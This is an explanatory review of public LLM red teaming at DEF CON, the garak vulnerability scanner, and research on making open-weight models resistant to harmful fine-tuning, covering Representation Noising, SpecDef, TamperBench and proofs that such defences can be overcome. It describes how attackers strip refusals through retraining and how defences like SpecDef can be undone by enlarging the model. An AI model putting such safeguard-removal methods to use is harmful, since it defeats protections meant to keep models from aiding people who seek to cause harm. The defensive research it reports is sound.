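The public red teaming at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, reached far more people. In 2023, about 2,200 attendees tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AI Village, a community of people who work on machine learning and security, hosted the event. Its *Generative Red Team Recap* names Majumdar as a participant in discussions around the time of a pilot event that March, and credits AVID members with writing most of the pilot's first challenges. It does not list a role for Majumdar at the main event.

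A second trial, at Howard University, supports the paper's case for mixed teams. One organiser could not grade several submissions because they required cultural knowledge the organiser lacked.

However, the 2023 event was a contest to find single examples of bad behaviour, which is close to what Majumdar and colleagues later criticised. In 2024, AI Village instead asked participants to write proper reports on flaws. That year 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). A panel from the institute's safety programme paid those who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. Participants thus practised disclosure as well as testing, and the developer had people ready to respond, although the test still covered a model rather than a finished product.

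### How much can software do?

Majumdar and colleagues think software can do much of what companies now call red teaming. Majumdar helped write the paper on one such tool, garak, an open-source scanner for language models. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to the scanners that security teams use to examine computer networks. The tool sends a model many test prompts, grouped into sets that each target one kind of weakness, and other programs judge whether the answers are failures. It can also vary the prompts automatically. It produces a report and can send its findings to AVID.

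The automatic judging is imperfect. Some checks only look for particular words, while others use trained classifiers, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that their accuracy may vary between models. The prompts in the 2024 version were all in English. Garak also does not cover wider system problems such as weak access controls, so it would not catch the missing identity check at the shop.

Derczynski and colleagues also write that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless". The tests can change with each run, and a failure that matters in one product may be harmless in another. The same caution applies to the garak results in AVID.

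Practitioners seem wary of automated tools in general. Of 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues asked, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate or did not suit their needs.

Vijil, the start-up Majumdar co-founded, sells tools for testing agents. Vijil engineer Anuj Tambwekar argues in the summary of a June 2026 talk at QCon AI, a conference for software engineers, that one-off audits are not enough because new failures and attacks keep appearing. The summary recommends that companies test how an agent behaves before release and keep learning from it in use. Vijil has a commercial interest in this view, although the 2025 paper also recommends continuous monitoring. The talk's title lists safety, security and reliability as goals, but the summary does not explain how Vijil measures them or give any results, so it is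 not evidence that the tools work.

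## Can a released model be made hard to retrain for harm?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so any protection against harmful fine-tuning has to be in place before release. Harmful fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of altered text models with disabled safeguards already exist. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make removing it laborious. Researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights.

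### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed an early defence that works without any control over the model after release. Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University led the work, and Majumdar was the seventh of ten authors. They judged a defence by four conditions:

- Resistance: an attacker should need as many training steps as possible, ideally more than they can afford.
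- Stability: the defended model should do about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- Generalisation: the defence should hold against harmful examples that the defender did not use.
- Trainability: people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, about as quickly and as well as before.

The first and last conditions are in tension. A model that nobody could train would be perfectly resistant, but there would be much less reason to release its weights.

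The method is itself a round of fine-tuning, which the developer does before release. It minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}$$

The first part is the model's error in predicting harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary ability. The second is the error in predicting harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training makes those predictions worse. The third measures how far the model's representations of harmful text (the numbers it computes internally for that text) are from random noise, and training reduces this distance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the third and second parts, respectively.

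#### Why should removing information help?

Earlier studies had suggested that ordinary safety training teaches a model to avoid using its harmful abilities without removing them, so an attacker would need little retraining to bring them back. If the model's representations of harmful text were noise, it would have to learn the harmful task again.

Rosati and colleagues expressed this idea with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For an input $X$ and its representation $Z$,

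$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the representation. If the representation is pure noise, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero. The model computes its output from the representation, so the output cannot reveal more about the input than the representation does.

They then borrowed a formula for the probability that training gets from one set of weights to another in a given time. That probability depends on the difference in loss between the two and on the gradients along the way, which determine how training changes the weights. From this they argued that the starting weights with the least mutual information make the harmful weights hardest to reach. But their derivation leaves out the randomness of training and sets another term to zero, though they acknowledge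 that this term might matter a great deal.

#### The 2024 results

The researchers tested Representation Noising on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. They attacked it at six strengths and used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of its answers to new harmful questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.05 before any attack and between 0.47 and 0.74 afterwards. With Representation Noising, it scored between 0.08 and 0.13 after an attack. Extra training on refusals gave no protection, with scores between 0.74 and 0.76 after an attack.

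The method also did well on the other three conditions. The defended model scored 0.45 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.46 for the original. After harmless fine-tuning on five tasks that turn text into structured data, it matched the original almost exactly. To test generalisation, the researchers left five categories of harm out of the defence, then attacked the model with them. Harmfulness reached at most 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model.

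A further experiment supports the idea that the defence has to reach deep into the model. The researchers repeated the method while holding some of the model's 32 layers fixed. With roughly the first ten fixed, the defence failed completely, and harmfulness after an attack was 0.72 or 0.73. With the middle ten fixed, it was between 0.13 and 0.56, and with the last twelve fixed, it barely changed. Inconsistently with this pattern, fixing only the last layer let harmfulness rise to 0.67 in one of three attacks, although fixing the last twelve did not. This may reflect the method's sensitivity to small changes in its set-up.

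The paper gives direct evidence of that sensitivity. The main results use one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. With another seed the defence withstood longer attacks, and with a third it failed against an attack it survived in the main results.

The researchers also found attacks that defeated the method. A stronger attack raised harmfulness to 0.74, as high as without any defence. An attack that used 100 harmful questions from an unfamiliar dataset did too, but with familiar questions it reached only 0.06. Adding other questions from the new dataset to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. A defender would therefore have to guess what data an attacker will use, which is a serious weakness because the attacker can choose the data after the defence is built.

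### Later tests

Other researchers soon challenged the results. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-test of Representation Noising and a rival method, TAR, in which changes as small as a new random seed overturned the original conclusions.

In February 2026, Rosati, Majumdar and others published a harder test of their own in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a different task. The attacker's goal was to teach the model to score above 60% on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The defences were supposed to suppress that knowledge and keep it from coming back. The table gives the average number of training steps to reach the goal at five learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step:

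| Learning rate | No defence | Representation Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93 | Not reached in 510 |
| Second | 30 | 40 |
| Third | 20 | 30 |
| Fourth | 20 | 30 |
| Highest | 10 | 33 |

The defence added only 10 to 23 steps at four of the five settings. It caused a real delay at the lowest rate, but the attacker chooses the rate. None of the other earlier defences in the comparison held up across the settings either.

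This does not show that the 2024 figures were wrong, since the model and the task had changed. Representation Noising was originally meant to keep models from complying with harmful requests, but here it had to suppress knowledge. However, the February paper reports that the method also failed in a new test of harmful fine-tuning, a task much closer to its original purpose.

### SpecDef

The same paper introduces another defence, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation). It changes the model's weights without removing anything, so that the model gives the same outputs but responds badly to further training.

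It relies on the fact that training has to take small steps where the loss curves sharply. Suppose a model has just two weights, $u$ and $v$, and training tries to bring both to zero by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10{,}000\,u^2 + v^2\right)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies $u$ by $1 - 10{,}000\eta$ and $v$ by $1 - \eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.0002, $u$ changes sign and grows at every step, and training breaks down. If $\eta$ is 0.0001, $u$ reaches zero in one step, but $v$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes almost 7,000 steps to halve. Without the factor of 10,000, a single step with $\eta = 1$ would bring both weights to zero.

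SpecDef creates this kind of steep direction on purpose. It scales up the largest singular values of a few of the model's weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. It then compensates elsewhere so that the outputs stay the same. Ordinary benchmark scores changed by no more than about one percentage point.

In the WMDP-bio test, a multiplier of 10,000 made every run collapse within about ten steps, with scores of 20% or less. The researchers count a collapse as a success because it leaves the attacker with a useless model. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. Some runs still produced a harmful model at 10,000, and only a multiplier of one million made them all collapse.

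SpecDef fails the 2024 trainability condition because it blocks harmless fine-tuning too. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could target particular kinds of data. Until then, SpecDef mainly suits a developer who wants people to use a model but not adapt it.

#### The limit on this kind of defence

The paper also proves that a knowledgeable attacker can overcome SpecDef and any other defence that slows training in this way. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in the defended weights. The attacker can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$ by making the model roughly $k$ times as large. If $M$ is one million and $k$ is 3, the value falls to 100. The defender can make $M$ enormous, but the model size the attacker needs grows far more slowly.

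In an experiment on a small model, with 360 million parameters before the defence, restoring normal training made the defended model about four times larger at a multiplier of 100,000 and about ten times larger at ten million. Making the defence a hundred times stronger thus left the attacker with a model only two and a half times larger.

The researchers therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the model, from security, where someone is. SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals while adapting it for customer service, and it could deter an attacker with little skill or money. It would not stop a government that wanted help with a weapon.

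### Does removing information guarantee anything?

The February theorem covers defences that slow training, but it leaves open whether a model with no harmful information left in it would be safe from quick retraining. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, again including Majumdar, proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that such a model might not be safe.

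Their proof uses a model with a single parameter, $a$. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the output is $aX$. The harmful task is to output the input unchanged. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so it always outputs 0. The output has zero mutual information with the right answer, so nobody could work out the answer from it.

An attacker now trains the model on the task. The squared-error loss is

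$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$$

because $X^2$ is always 1. The gradient of this loss is $a - 1$, which equals $-1$ at the released value. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

The model now outputs $X$ and performs the task perfectly. It learned the task in the fewest possible steps, even though it had no information about the answer in its output.

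The example works because mutual information describes what the model computes at release, while the speed of learning depends on how the output responds to changes in the weights. Here the input still reaches the parameter $a$, so a small change in $a$ immediately affects the output.

In a second example, the output is $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters. Releasing the model at $a = 0, b = 1$ or at $a = 0, b = 0$ gives the same output, always zero, and the same mutual information. One step is again enough from the first starting point, but at the second both gradients are zero, so this kind of training makes no progress. Zero mutual information is therefore compatible both with relearning in one step and with never relearning.

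This undercuts the theory behind Representation Noising. An output that is always zero also carries no information about the input, so the one-parameter model meets the 2024 paper's condition as fully as any model could. The paper's argument may still explain why removal sometimes helps, but it is not a guarantee.

#### When removal still helps

Rosati and colleagues stress that their result concerns guarantees, and that removing information can still be useful. It can raise an attacker's starting loss or change how the weights respond to training.

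In one of their experiments, they trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on a task where guessing gives 50%, then removed what it had learned, which cut its accuracy from 91.7% to 53.4%. The model took about 252 steps to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a version that had never learned it, so the removal delayed relearning. But in a single further comparison, changing the weights while keeping the outputs exactly the same reduced the number of steps from 280 to 25.

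The October paper is more sceptical about filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start. It re-tests two models from the Deep Ignorance project, one of them trained on data without material on dangerous biology. After the same amount of retraining, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered one 68.9%. A version of the filtered model that had the same outputs at release reached 69.3%. The researchers conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect".

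That conclusion is stronger than their figures support. On questions held back from training, the equivalent version still scored lower than the unfiltered model, 54.0% against 60.0%. With only three runs of each, the size of the remaining gap is uncertain, but they have not shown that it is zero. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering and think leaving out whole fields of science can give lasting protection. Frank Rudzicz is an author of both papers.

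### Do other defences do better?

The broadest comparison suggests that defences do not make released models hard to retrain for harm. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging version of each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well is of little use to a criminal.

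All 21 models failed to resist tampering, each scoring above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under its worst attack. Tampering did not cause all of that harmfulness, since Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 beforehand. Five of the models had extra defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the reasoning test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

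TamperBench did not test Representation Noising, so it provides no direct evidence about that defence. Most of the models it tested had at most 8 billion parameters, although early tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. The benchmark deals with refusals and does not cover defences that keep harmful knowledge out of a model, such as filtering its training data.

Zloczower and colleagues noted that a defender has to commit to a defence before release, while an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. They tested six defences, again not including Representation Noising, on four models and kept up the attack for longer than usual. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attacker got a harmful model only by damaging its general ability.

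Defences can do better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster for those conditions. Booster cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another model harmfulness was still 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.
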